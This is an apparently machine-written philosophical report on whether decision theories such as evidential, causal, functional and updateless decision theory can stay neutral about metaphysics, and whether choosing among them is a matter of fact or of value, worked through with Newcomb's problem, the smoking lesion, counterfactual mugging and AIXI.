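# Metaphysical neutrality in decision theory, and whether choosing a decision theory is a matter of fact or of value

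## What must a decision theory be told before it can recommend an act?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, in most examples a person. A particular decision theory is a rule that uses an agent's beliefs and preferences to rank the acts open to it. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which recommend the same act in most ordinary situations but different acts in some peculiar cases, many of which involve someone who can foresee what the agent will do. More than fifty years of argument over these cases have raised two questions. Can a rule stay neutral about metaphysical questions, such as what causation is or whether the future is already settled? And is one of the rules correct as a matter of fact, or does a preference among them express what the chooser cares about?

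### The expected-utility sum

The usual starting point is a table. Its rows are *acts*, the things the agent can do. Its columns are *states*, ways the rest of the world might be, listed so that exactly one is true. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, which goes in the cell where they meet. The agent has a *credence* in each state (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) and assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number that measures how much she wants it.

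The numbers for utility come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for her. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could equally be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. The method doesn't depend on whether she is right to rank Cardiff first. Decision theory in this minimal form leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

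The orthodox rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the credences in the states:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

This formula can give bad advice when an act affects how likely each state is, because it allows only one credence per state. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, the outcome is worth 1 to her with studying and 5 without. If she is going to fail, it is worth −8 with studying and −2 without. Not studying is better in both cases, so the formula recommends it whatever her credence in passing. But studying changes her chance of passing. If we give her a credence in passing of 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, studying has the higher expected value,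 0.1 compared with −0.6.

So the weights have to be the probabilities of the states *if* the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ if A) × U(A and Sₙ)

### What the "if" leaves open

This sum is still incomplete, because "if" has more than one meaning. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of an agent who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, you can infer that she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100 and you ask what would have happened had she taken the $1, the answer is that she would be poorer. Both are legitimate ways of supposing that she took the $1, and they lead to different probabilities for what she ends up with.

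A decision theory therefore needs a *supposition rule*, which determines what else to treat as different when you imagine performing an act. The two older theories differ in this rule.

In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. For each act, the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that she had performed it, and she chooses the act whose performance would be the best news.

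*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* motivates it with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, but does not cause it. On this view, a good decision should aim to produce good outcomes rather than evidence of them. The theory has several formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probability of the conditional "if I did A, then S would obtain". David Lewis had the agent assign credences to hypotheses about what depends causally on her act, then average the act's utility across them. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's method, which needs a graph of what causes what. They set the act directly, recompute everything downstream of it, and leave the rest unchanged.

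Yudkowsky and Soares use the same expected-utility formula for every theory they compare, leaving open only how to interpret the hypothetical "if I did this". They take the idea from James Joyce, a causal decision theorist who proved a representation theorem in 1999 that covers both the causal and evidential readings. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. On Joyce's account, the rival theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about value.

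In most decisions, evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same act. If your act is correlated only with things it causes, conditioning on the act and intervening on it yield the same probabilities, so the theories agree. They can disagree only when the act is correlated with something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published such a case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. Such forecasts have been right 99 per cent of the time. You know all this, and you want only money, so dollars can stand in for utilities.

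| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's original problem lacked the tidy numbers of later versions. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that it had two opaque boxes and a predictor in whom you merely have "enormous confidence". Nozick was interested in a conflict between two principles that everybody had been using. The first, dominance, is to choose an act if it is better in every state. The second is to maximise expected utility, which Richard Jeffrey had recently reformulated with conditional probabilities. Jeffrey's version explains what goes wrong for the idle student, whose dominance reasoning ignores her influence on the exam. Nozick noticed that conditional probabilities can mislead too, when act and state are correlated but neither influences the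 other.

An evidential decision theorist calculates as follows. Given that you take one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Given that you take both, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the expected payoff of one-boxing as $999,000, but their stated accuracy of 99 per cent makes it $990,000.) With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

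On the causal calculation, your act has no influence on a box that the predictor filled or left empty before you arrived. Let p be your credence that it is full. That credence stays the same under both suppositions, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth

p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off for every p from 0 to 1. The textbook chapter illustrates this with an argument about an imagined friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so you know her advice without hearing it.

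Redrawing the table with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the columns does not resolve the conflict. Two-boxing no longer dominates in that table, since when the predictor is right it pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. But a causal decision theorist who considers what depends on her act will still choose two-boxing. If the opaque box is already full, her choice determines whether the predictor was right, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes and making the prediction wrong.

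### Supposing a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares introduced *functional decision theory* (FDT), which changes what the agent imagines varying. She chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, instead of imagining only her body moving differently while everything else stays the same. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum being something other than 7336 would imagine both displays changing.

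In Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled how the agent decides, so the forecast corresponds to the second calculator. If the agent's decision procedure outputs "one box", the agent takes one box, the forecast very probably matches, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If the procedure outputs "both", that probability drops to 0.01. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so FDT recommends taking one box.

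These figures are the same as EDT's, but FDT and EDT give different recommendations in a medical case. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer but that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook chapter assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both and −10 to cancer without smoking. It sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you do not. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of −7, against −2 for abstaining, so standard EDT recommends abstaining. On CDT, the chance of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is better by 1. FDT also recommends smoking, because the gene does not model anybody's reasoning, so imagining a different output gives no reason to imagine a different gene.

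| Theory | What varies with the act | What it needs besides credences in the states and utilities | Newcomb's problem | Smoking gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Whatever the act is evidence for | A probability above zero for each act it considers | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Whatever the act causes | A view of what causes what | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | Whatever depends on the output of the decision procedure | A view of what depends on that output, by causation or by logic | One box | Smoke |

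The third column lists what each theory must be told, and some entries are harder to supply than others. Pearl worked out in some detail how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no comparable method exists for the wider kind of dependence that FDT requires, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), the agent follows the policy that looked best before any observations came in. A policy is a plan that fixes an act for every situation the agent might face. UDT therefore ranks whole plans, whereas the theories above, as stated so far, rank only the acts available now. The original version, in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), picked one act at a time by its expected utility before any observations; a later revision moved to policies.

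The forum post *UDT1.01* gives the example of counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $10, and on heads it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now gains you nothing, and both EDT and CDT recommend refusing. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying was worth $45 more than refusing (half of $100, less half of $10), and an agent who follows UDT pays.

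### Where metaphysics comes in

A *metaphysical assumption* here means a claim about the basic nature of the world that ordinary evidence does not settle. The predictor's 99 per cent record is not one, since anyone can count the hits and misses. A claim about what causation is would be one. CDT needs some notion of causation, but Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy, and philosophers who keep the word disagree about what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory grants that EDT makes weaker metaphysical assumptions than CDT.

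Another example is determinism, the claim that the past and the laws of nature together permit only one future. The causal calculation above held the past fixed and varied the choice. If determinism is true, no world with the same past and laws contains the other choice, so it is unclear what the agent is supposed to imagine.

A decision theory also needs an *agent ontology*, a view of what the deciding agent is. CDT in its usual form treats the decision as an event in one particular body, while FDT treats it as the output of a function that a predictor's model may also compute. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, but philosophers dispute whether their theory can work without taking a position on it.

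The fourth example is the reality of other possible worlds. The agent who pays $10 after tails pays for the sake of a heads branch that did not happen, and her payment looks different if that branch exists somewhere. Dai suggested that a general decision theory should assume by default a multiverse in which every mathematical structure physically exists. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, and do not require those scenarios to be real.

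A decision theory has *metaphysical neutrality* if it gives acceptable advice without relying on metaphysical assumptions. The first question in this report is whether such a theory is possible, and whether its user would get worse results because of its neutrality. The second is whether there is a fact about which decision theory is correct. Realists about decision theory hold that there is, and anti-realists deny it.

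The two are connected, as Newcomb's problem shows. Two people facing the boxes can agree about the predictor's record and assign the same utilities to the same sums. They can also agree that the money is already in place or already absent, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is there. Yet one takes a single box and the other takes both. Opening the box will not settle their disagreement, because the one-boxer expected to find a million in it and the two-boxer expected to find it empty. Philosophers are divided in roughly this way. Nozick reported that people "divide almost evenly", with each side finding its own answer obvious. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

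If two people who follow different decision theories agree on every ordinary fact, they must differ in their metaphysics, their norms of rationality, or their values. If they differ in metaphysics, and one of them is mistaken about causation or about what she herself is, then a neutral theory could not settle the disagreement, and the correct choice would depend on the correct metaphysics. But an evidential decision theorist can believe in causation as firmly as anyone and still leave it out of her rule, as Jeffrey did for the sake of parsimony. If the two share a metaphysics, then either they disagree about a norm, and one of them may be wrong, or they care about different things, and perhaps neither is wrong.

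Joyce's remark that the theories do not compete over value only partly excludes the last option. His theorem concerns how an agent values her prospects once she has adopted a perspective on her acts, and it leaves the choice of perspective open.

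## Can a theory that assumes less about the world bring its user less utility?

Someone whose decision theory leaves out metaphysics might get less utility as a result. In a forum discussion of determinism, one commenter argued that people who can make real choices can bring about better futures than the one already determined for them, so a theory that considers only what is possible in a deterministic world gives up utility. Another participant asked for a situation in which anyone would lose utility this way. The commenter described an agent who is only trying to find out which world she is in, when she should be trying to choose well. The commenter was criticizing her attitude, and didn't identify a decision in which a neutral theory leaves her with less utility.

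A more precise version of the argument goes like this:

1. In some decisions, the best act under one metaphysical hypothesis differs from the best act under another, although the agent has the same ordinary evidence either way.
2. A rule that ignores these hypotheses recommends the same act under all of them.
3. So under at least one hypothesis, this rule recommends an act that is not the best.
4. A rule built for that hypothesis would recommend the best act.
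5. So if that hypothesis is true, someone who uses the first rule gets less utility than someone who uses the rule built for it.

The steps follow, but the conclusion does not establish that the hypothesis in step 5 is true, so the first rule may lose its user no utility in the actual world. A rule built for determinism also gives the same advice whether or not determinism is true, and its user does worse if it is false. The argument therefore counts against neutral theories in particular only if people can have good grounds for the hypothesis they build into a theory.

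Premise 1 has some support from work on Newcomb's problem. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. In the one-boxer's game, you set the probability that you take one box, and the predictor sets the probability of each forecast *given* your choice. If the predictor makes the forecast match your choice, you do best by taking one box. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast outright, and you set the probabilities of your acts independently of the forecast, so you do best by taking both boxes.

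A player cannot be in both games at once. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever act she chooses, and she might choose either, then the forecast carries information about her act, so the two are not independent. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, which is why Wolpert and Benford regard perfect prediction as a distraction. They say their solution needs only probability theory and expected utility, not free will or causality. But the player must still work out which game she is in, and on their own account the usual statement of the problem does not specify this. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, traces the disagreement to the definition of free choice. It assigns one-boxing to a weaker definition ("contingent") and two-boxing to a stronger one ("independent"). If either paper is right, the best act depends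 on something that the predictor's record does not determine.

### Three senses of neutrality

Premise 2 concerns rules that ignore a hypothesis, but people who call a decision theory neutral may mean any of three things.

The simplest form of neutrality is *silence*. A theory is silent about a hypothesis if its recommendations make no use of that hypothesis. EDT is silent about causation because it gives the same recommendations to any two people with the same conditional probabilities and utilities, even if one of them agrees with Russell that there are no causes.

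*Robustness* means doing well whichever hypothesis is true. Avoiding metaphysical assumptions does not guarantee it. For example, always picking the option whose description comes first alphabetically requires no metaphysical assumptions, but nobody should expect good results from that rule.

*Spreading credence* means that the agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and weights her expected results accordingly. This approach is not silent, and it is not necessarily robust, since the weights affect the advice and may favour a hypothesis that turns out to be false.

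Metaphysical neutrality means giving acceptable advice without relying on a metaphysical assumption. The usual proposal for coming close to this is to spread credence.

### A larger visible box

In this invented example, you face a visible box containing $400,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you may take the opaque box or both. Nobody has played before. You are considering two hypotheses. On the first, your choices are determined, and a predictor who forecasts them with 99 per cent accuracy has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. On the second, your choices are unpredictable, and somebody tossed a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box.

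If the first hypothesis is true, people who take one box average $990,000, as in Newcomb's problem. People who take both average

0.01 × $1,400,000 + 0.99 × $400,000 = $410,000.

If the second is true, the box is full half the time whatever anyone does, so one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $900,000.

| | Determined and predicted | Unpredictable, coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
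| Take both boxes | $410,000 | $900,000 |

A silent rule has to recommend the same act under both hypotheses. If it recommends taking one box, its user averages $400,000 less under the second hypothesis than she would by taking both, and if it recommends taking both, she averages $580,000 less under the first than she would by taking one. Neither act is robust, and it isn't clear which comes closer. One-boxing has the better worst average ($500,000, compared with $410,000), but it can leave her with nothing, while two-boxing always gets her at least $400,000.

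An agent who spreads her credence can at least say when to do which. Let c be her credence in the first hypothesis. One-boxing has the higher weighted average when

c × $990,000 + (1 − c) × $500,000 > c × $410,000 + (1 − c) × $900,000,

which holds when c is greater than about 0.41. More generally, with m dollars in the visible box the threshold is m/980,000. That is why the case needs such a large visible box. With the traditional $1,000, one-boxing is better for any credence above about 0.001, and someone who one-boxes without thinking about determinism at all risks losing an average of only $1,000. How much a silent theory can cost depends on the prizes as much as on the metaphysics.

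### The standard of success

A causal decision theorist will reject the left-hand column as a guide to choice. As in Newcomb's problem, she holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and expects $400,000 more from taking both boxes, just as she would if a coin had decided the contents. By her calculation, two-boxing is best under both hypotheses, so the case does not support premise 1.

She doesn't deny that one-boxers would end up richer under the first hypothesis. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) discusses a related problem and describes a reply he finds in Joyce. According to this reply, evidential decision theorists seem to do better because they have better options, but they still choose irrationally among them. The $990,000 and the $410,000 compare people who mostly found a full box with people who mostly found an empty one.

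So the argument needs a standard of success before it can start. The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* objects that the obvious standard only appears to be well defined. That standard ranks one theory above another if the choices it recommends lead to better outcomes. In the $400,000 case, one-boxers and two-boxers could both accept it and still disagree about what "lead to" means.

Using average winnings as the standard raises a further difficulty. The two hypotheses in the example differ in the results they predict as well as in their metaphysics, and a few hundred games would show which predictions were right. Determinism also doesn't guarantee a 99 per cent accurate predictor, because a determined choice could still be too complicated for anyone to forecast. If both hypotheses instead gave the opaque box the same chance of being full for each act, each act's average payoff would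 be the same under both. A person who wants only money and judges acts by those averages would then have no reason to care which hypothesis is true.

When the observable results are the same, metaphysics matters to a theory's user only if she wants something besides those results or judges acts by something other than their average results, such as what the acts cause. In the first case it matters because of her values, and in the second because of her supposition rule.

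### Worlds that punish a theory

Some people make the stronger claim that no decision theory is best in every possible universe. This is easy to show if any universe is allowed, because for any theory we can imagine a mind reader who fines everyone who follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point and give examples that would defeat their own theory, including a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and to no one else. Such examples can also make a terrible theory look good. A commenter on the forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a being who gives $1,000 to followers of the alphabetical rule and tortures everybody else for a year.

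We learn little about neutrality from these cases, because it is just as easy to design cases in which a theory full of metaphysical commitments does badly. They rule out only a theory that does at least as well as every rival in every case.

A universe can be a problem for a decision theory even if nobody in it hands out punishments. In another forum exchange, a commenter complained that nobody has proved that a single decision theory applies to all possible universes, and listed some in which any theory might fail. In one, nothing the agent wants is possible. In others, there are infinite amounts of what she wants, infinitely many copies of her, or no causal connection between decisions and results.

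The person on the other side of the exchange saw no reason why a change of universe should stop decision theory from working. If you care about a universe, you can be the kind of person whose being that way makes it better. The replies to the individual cases were roughly these:

- If nothing you want is possible, no other approach will do better either.
- A remote chance of controlling infinite matter would swamp every other concern if utility were unbounded, so our utilities must be bounded.
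- Infinitely many copies are no problem as long as your being a certain kind of person implies that the copies are too.
- Causal connections are unnecessary if somebody knows what kind of person you are, even without making a copy of you.

The first reply seems right, and it shows that a universe can be hopeless for everyone without counting against any particular theory. The other three depend on assumptions. One assumes that utilities are bounded, which is a claim about what people want. The replies about copies and causation assume that whatever correlates with being a certain kind of person counts as a result of being that kind of person. FDT's rule for supposing an act is much like this, and a causal decision theorist would not accept it. The respondent also conceded that being a particular kind of person won't help if nothing in the universe depends on what kind of person you are. So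 this defence covers many universes, but it is not neutral about how to suppose an act.

### The restriction to fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the punishing cases by comparing theories only on *fair* problems, those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They claim that FDT appears superior to EDT and CDT in these problems. The restriction excludes the mind reader who rewards followers of EDT whatever they do, and anyone who pays you now for what you would do in a different problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to whether you take one box, not to how you arrived at the choice.

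The condition that the agent's beliefs are accurate also matters, because those beliefs may include hypotheses about the world, such as what depends on her choice. If a theory wins every fair problem, then it does well when its user has the right hypotheses. We would still not know how it does when her hypotheses are wrong or she has none, which is the situation the argument about neutrality concerns.

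Even with this restriction, it is doubtful that any theory can outperform all the others. *Problematic Problems for TDT* concerns timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. The post begins with a plainly unfair problem, in which the opaque box is empty if the predictor detects a TDT agent, and then describes two problems that look fair.

In the first, the predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, and that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. The visible box contains $1,000. A real TDT agent reasons that her choice will match the simulation's, so she takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent took only the opaque box, take both, and leave with $1,001,000.

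In the second problem, there are ten boxes, and the money is in whichever box a simulated TDT agent was least likely to choose. If several tie, the predictor uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which gives her a 10 per cent chance of getting the money. Agents who use other theories can follow this reasoning and take box 1. In both problems the payout depends on which boxes you take, and the predictor doesn't check which theory you use.

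Some commenters replied that the first problem is unfair because the TDT agent is the only one who can't rule out being the simulation. A variant removes this disparity. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The TDT agent still takes one box and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000. (The comment mistakenly gives $500,500.) Another commenter denied that this counts in favour of CDT, because taking one box is worth about half a million dollars to an agent whatever the other theory's followers do. The CDT agent therefore makes a mistake by taking both, and comes out ahead only because the TDT agent doesn't make the same mistake. On this view, the TDT agent does the best she can, even though the CDT agent gets more.

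Skalse generalizes these cases into a problem that can be constructed for any decision theory, here called XDT. You may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. You know all of this.

- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
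- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty. A follower who might take it can do worse than someone who is sure to take the transparent box.

In each case some other theory does better. Whoever sets up the boxes must be able to compute what XDT recommends, but doesn't need to know who will be choosing or which theory they follow. The contents of the boxes are the same for everyone, so Joyce's point about better options doesn't apply. If fairness requires only that payouts depend on acts, the problem is fair. Forum contributors have proved a related result in a formal model that expresses both agents and problems as statements about what is provable.

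Skalse discusses three replies. The first is to exclude the problem as unfair, which requires a principle that nobody has yet supplied. The second is that an XDT follower and her rival do not face the same problem. They have physically identical surroundings and have made the same observations, but if each knows her own theory, they have different credences about what they will do, and so about what they will get. If "the same problem" requires the same credences, the counterexample fails. But then many comparisons in Newcomb's problem fail too, because evidential and causal decision theorists who know their own theories also expect different contents in the opaque box.

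Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar idea in a footnote. They would compare one agent's performance in a game that punishes acting like *her* with another agent's performance in a game that punishes acting like *him*. They admit they have no general way to translate one game into the other.

The third reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, even though followers of other theories get more. If it had recommended the opaque box, its followers would have got nothing. Yet it seems wrong to criticise a follower of a rival theory who takes the opaque box and finds $2,000, so the right choice would have to depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects that this reply amounts to the second one.

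How much this should worry someone choosing a theory depends on which problems she expects to face. *Problematic Problems for TDT* ends by asking whether predictors are more likely to pose Newcomb's problem or the problems that defeat TDT. That is an empirical question, and decision theory already accounts for uncertainty about the world.

### Putting the metaphysics into the credences

The main reply to the argument that a neutral theory brings its user less utility is that hypotheses about determinism, causation or other worlds belong among the agent's beliefs. A decision theory can be used to decide whether to carry an umbrella without containing a weather forecast, because the agent supplies the forecast. In the same way, she can add metaphysical hypotheses to the columns of her decision table and calculate expected utility as usual.

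Such a rule takes the hypotheses into account, so premise 2 is false of it. In the $400,000 case, suppose one person has a credence of 0.7 that her choices are determined and predicted, and another has a credence of 0.2. If both use the averages in the table, the first expects $843,000 from one box and $557,000 from both boxes, so she takes one. The second expects $598,000 from one box and $802,000 from both, so she takes both. They follow the same rule, which contains no metaphysical assumptions itself.

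The reply also implies that if the first person turns out to have been unpredictable, her beliefs are to blame for the $400,000 she loses on average by taking one box. At a credence of 0.5, one-boxing is the better act, with an expected value of $745,000. Someone who learned the truth before choosing would expect $945,000, so the information is worth $200,000 to her, though a silent rule could not use it.

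A positive result in the formal model mentioned above fits this picture. It concerns a version of UDT that searches for proofs that an act leads to a good outcome. In every problem that is provably fair in the model, this agent does as well as any agent can, provided that somebody adds the right true statements to its axioms. These statements specify which outcome follows from which act. The same rule works in every such problem only because somebody has supplied the facts that were hard to find out.

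All this is a substantial achievement for the neutral side. Yet it leaves two things outside the credences.

One is the supposition rule. A third person also has a credence of 0.7 that her choices are determined and predicted, but she follows CDT and puts all her causal beliefs into her credences as well. She takes both boxes, because on her calculation this adds $400,000 under either hypothesis. She and the first person can agree about how probable it is that the box is full given each act, and about what the act causes. They disagree about which of these to use in evaluating the act, and adding columns to the table will not settle that disagreement.

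The agent could try to be uncertain about the rule too. Boris Kment has proposed a way to weight evidential and causal evaluations together, and other philosophers have suggested hedging between whole theories. But a credence of 0.6 in CDT presupposes that there is a fact about whether CDT is right, which an anti-realist denies. The agent would also still need a rule for turning her credences into a choice.

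The other is the *prior*, her credences before any evidence comes in. Different priors are often harmless, since two people who disagree about the bias of a coin will usually come to agree as they watch more tosses. But if two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that either person will ever observe, evidence won't change the ratio between the hypotheses' probabilities. Metaphysical hypotheses are often like this, so someone who starts on one side of a threshold such as 0.41 may stay there for life, however carefully she reasons.

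EDT also has a problem with priors about one's own behaviour. An agent who is already certain that she will take one box cannot work out the probability of anything given that she takes both, so she takes one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing that extreme priors of this kind can make EDT recommend anything, whatever else the agent knows about the world.

The most ambitious attempt at an impartial prior is probably AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI treats every program for a chosen universal computer as a hypothesis about its environment, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that contradict its observations, and picks the act with the highest expected reward. It still makes one large assumption, that its environment is computable. Its prior also depends on the choice of computer, since a hypothesis that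 takes a short program on one computer may take a long program on another.

For pure prediction, the choice of reference universal Turing machine (UTM) matters little, because it changes the bounds on performance only by a constant. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that an unlucky or malicious choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM". An adversary can exploit any other prior too, since Skalse's recipe also works if the contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT permits agents *with a particular prior* to do.

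Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent gets more reward in one environment without getting less in another. But Leike and Hutter show that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not separate good policies from bad ones or provide the robustness that a neutral theory needs.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. The software in Google's self-driving car would drive better than AIXI, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with roads. Here a theory that assumes less does bring its user less utility. But the car's engineers could learn about roads by observing them, and someone who wants to build determinism into her decision theory has no comparable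 source of knowledge.

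## Can a decision theory do without the idea of causation?

EDT is the leading candidate for a theory that assumes little, because its rule never mentions causes. Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts, states and outcomes as *propositions*, things that can be true or false, such as "I smoke" or "tomorrow will be sunny". The agent assigns each proposition a credence and a *desirability*, which measures how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true.

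Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains how the two fit together. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B).

An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. She can also prefer one proposition to another when she controls neither, as when she prefers sun tomorrow to rain. EDT ranks all these propositions on the same scale, and when she has a choice, it recommends the most desirable of the propositions she can make true.

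Doing without causation has attractions besides economy. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that a follower of CDT has to say that rational people sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than another they could have chosen. CDT also requires more care in setting up the decision table. If the columns are the levels of utility the agent might end up with, and she gives each column the same weight whichever act she is considering, then every act gets the same score. Lewis avoided this by allowing only columns that describe what depends causally on what. In EDT, any way of dividing up the possibilities gives the same answer, provided that each act and state together settle everything she cares about.

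### The smoking lesion

The trouble comes from cases like the smoking gene, where an act is a sign of a harm it does not cause. Philosophers often call this case the smoking lesion, after versions with a brain lesion in place of the gene. Suppose this time that smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100. The probability of cancer is 0.20 given that she smokes and 0.02 given that she abstains. Then on EDT smoking scores

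0.20 × (10 − 100) + 0.80 × 10 = −10,

and abstaining scores

0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2.

So EDT recommends abstaining.

To see what CDT makes of the case, we can fill in some details that produce these probabilities. Say that 95 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of abstainers carry the gene, and that cancer strikes 21 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of everyone else. The expected utilities are:

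| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −11 | 9 |
| Abstain | −21 | −1 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both columns, so CDT recommends it whatever her credence that she has the gene. On the causal view, abstaining would give her reassuring evidence about her genes without changing them, and she would lose 10 units of utility.

An evidential decision theorist could accept this and recommend abstaining, since abstainers come out ahead on average, just as one-boxers do. But several defenders of EDT have argued that the theory doesn't recommend abstaining in any realistic case.

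### The tickle defence

Their argument, the *tickle defence*, goes like this:

1. The gene leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. Someone who is deciding whether to smoke can tell whether she has the urge.
3. The urge is evidence about the gene. Once she has taken it into account, whether she goes on to smoke tells her nothing further about the gene.
4. So, for her, cancer is equally probable given either act, and EDT recommends smoking.

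In the jargon, the urge *screens off* the act from the gene. Suppose that everyone with the gene has the urge and nobody else does. If she feels it, her probability of cancer is 0.21 whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores −11 and abstaining −21. If she doesn't feel it, the scores are 9 and −1. These are the figures in the causal table, but her decision rule uses no causal notion. She knows whether she feels the urge, so the original probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, which were right for a person about whom we know only whether she smokes, don't apply to her.

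Partial screening would be enough for EDT to recommend smoking. With these stakes, EDT recommends abstaining only if the probability of cancer given smoking exceeds the probability given abstaining by more than 0.10. The difference starts at 0.18, so an urge that accounted for half of it would reduce it to 0.09.

Some causes of smoking might produce no urge that anyone could notice. Ellery Eells therefore replaced the tickle with a *metatickle*, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He argued that a gene can affect a rational agent's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene.

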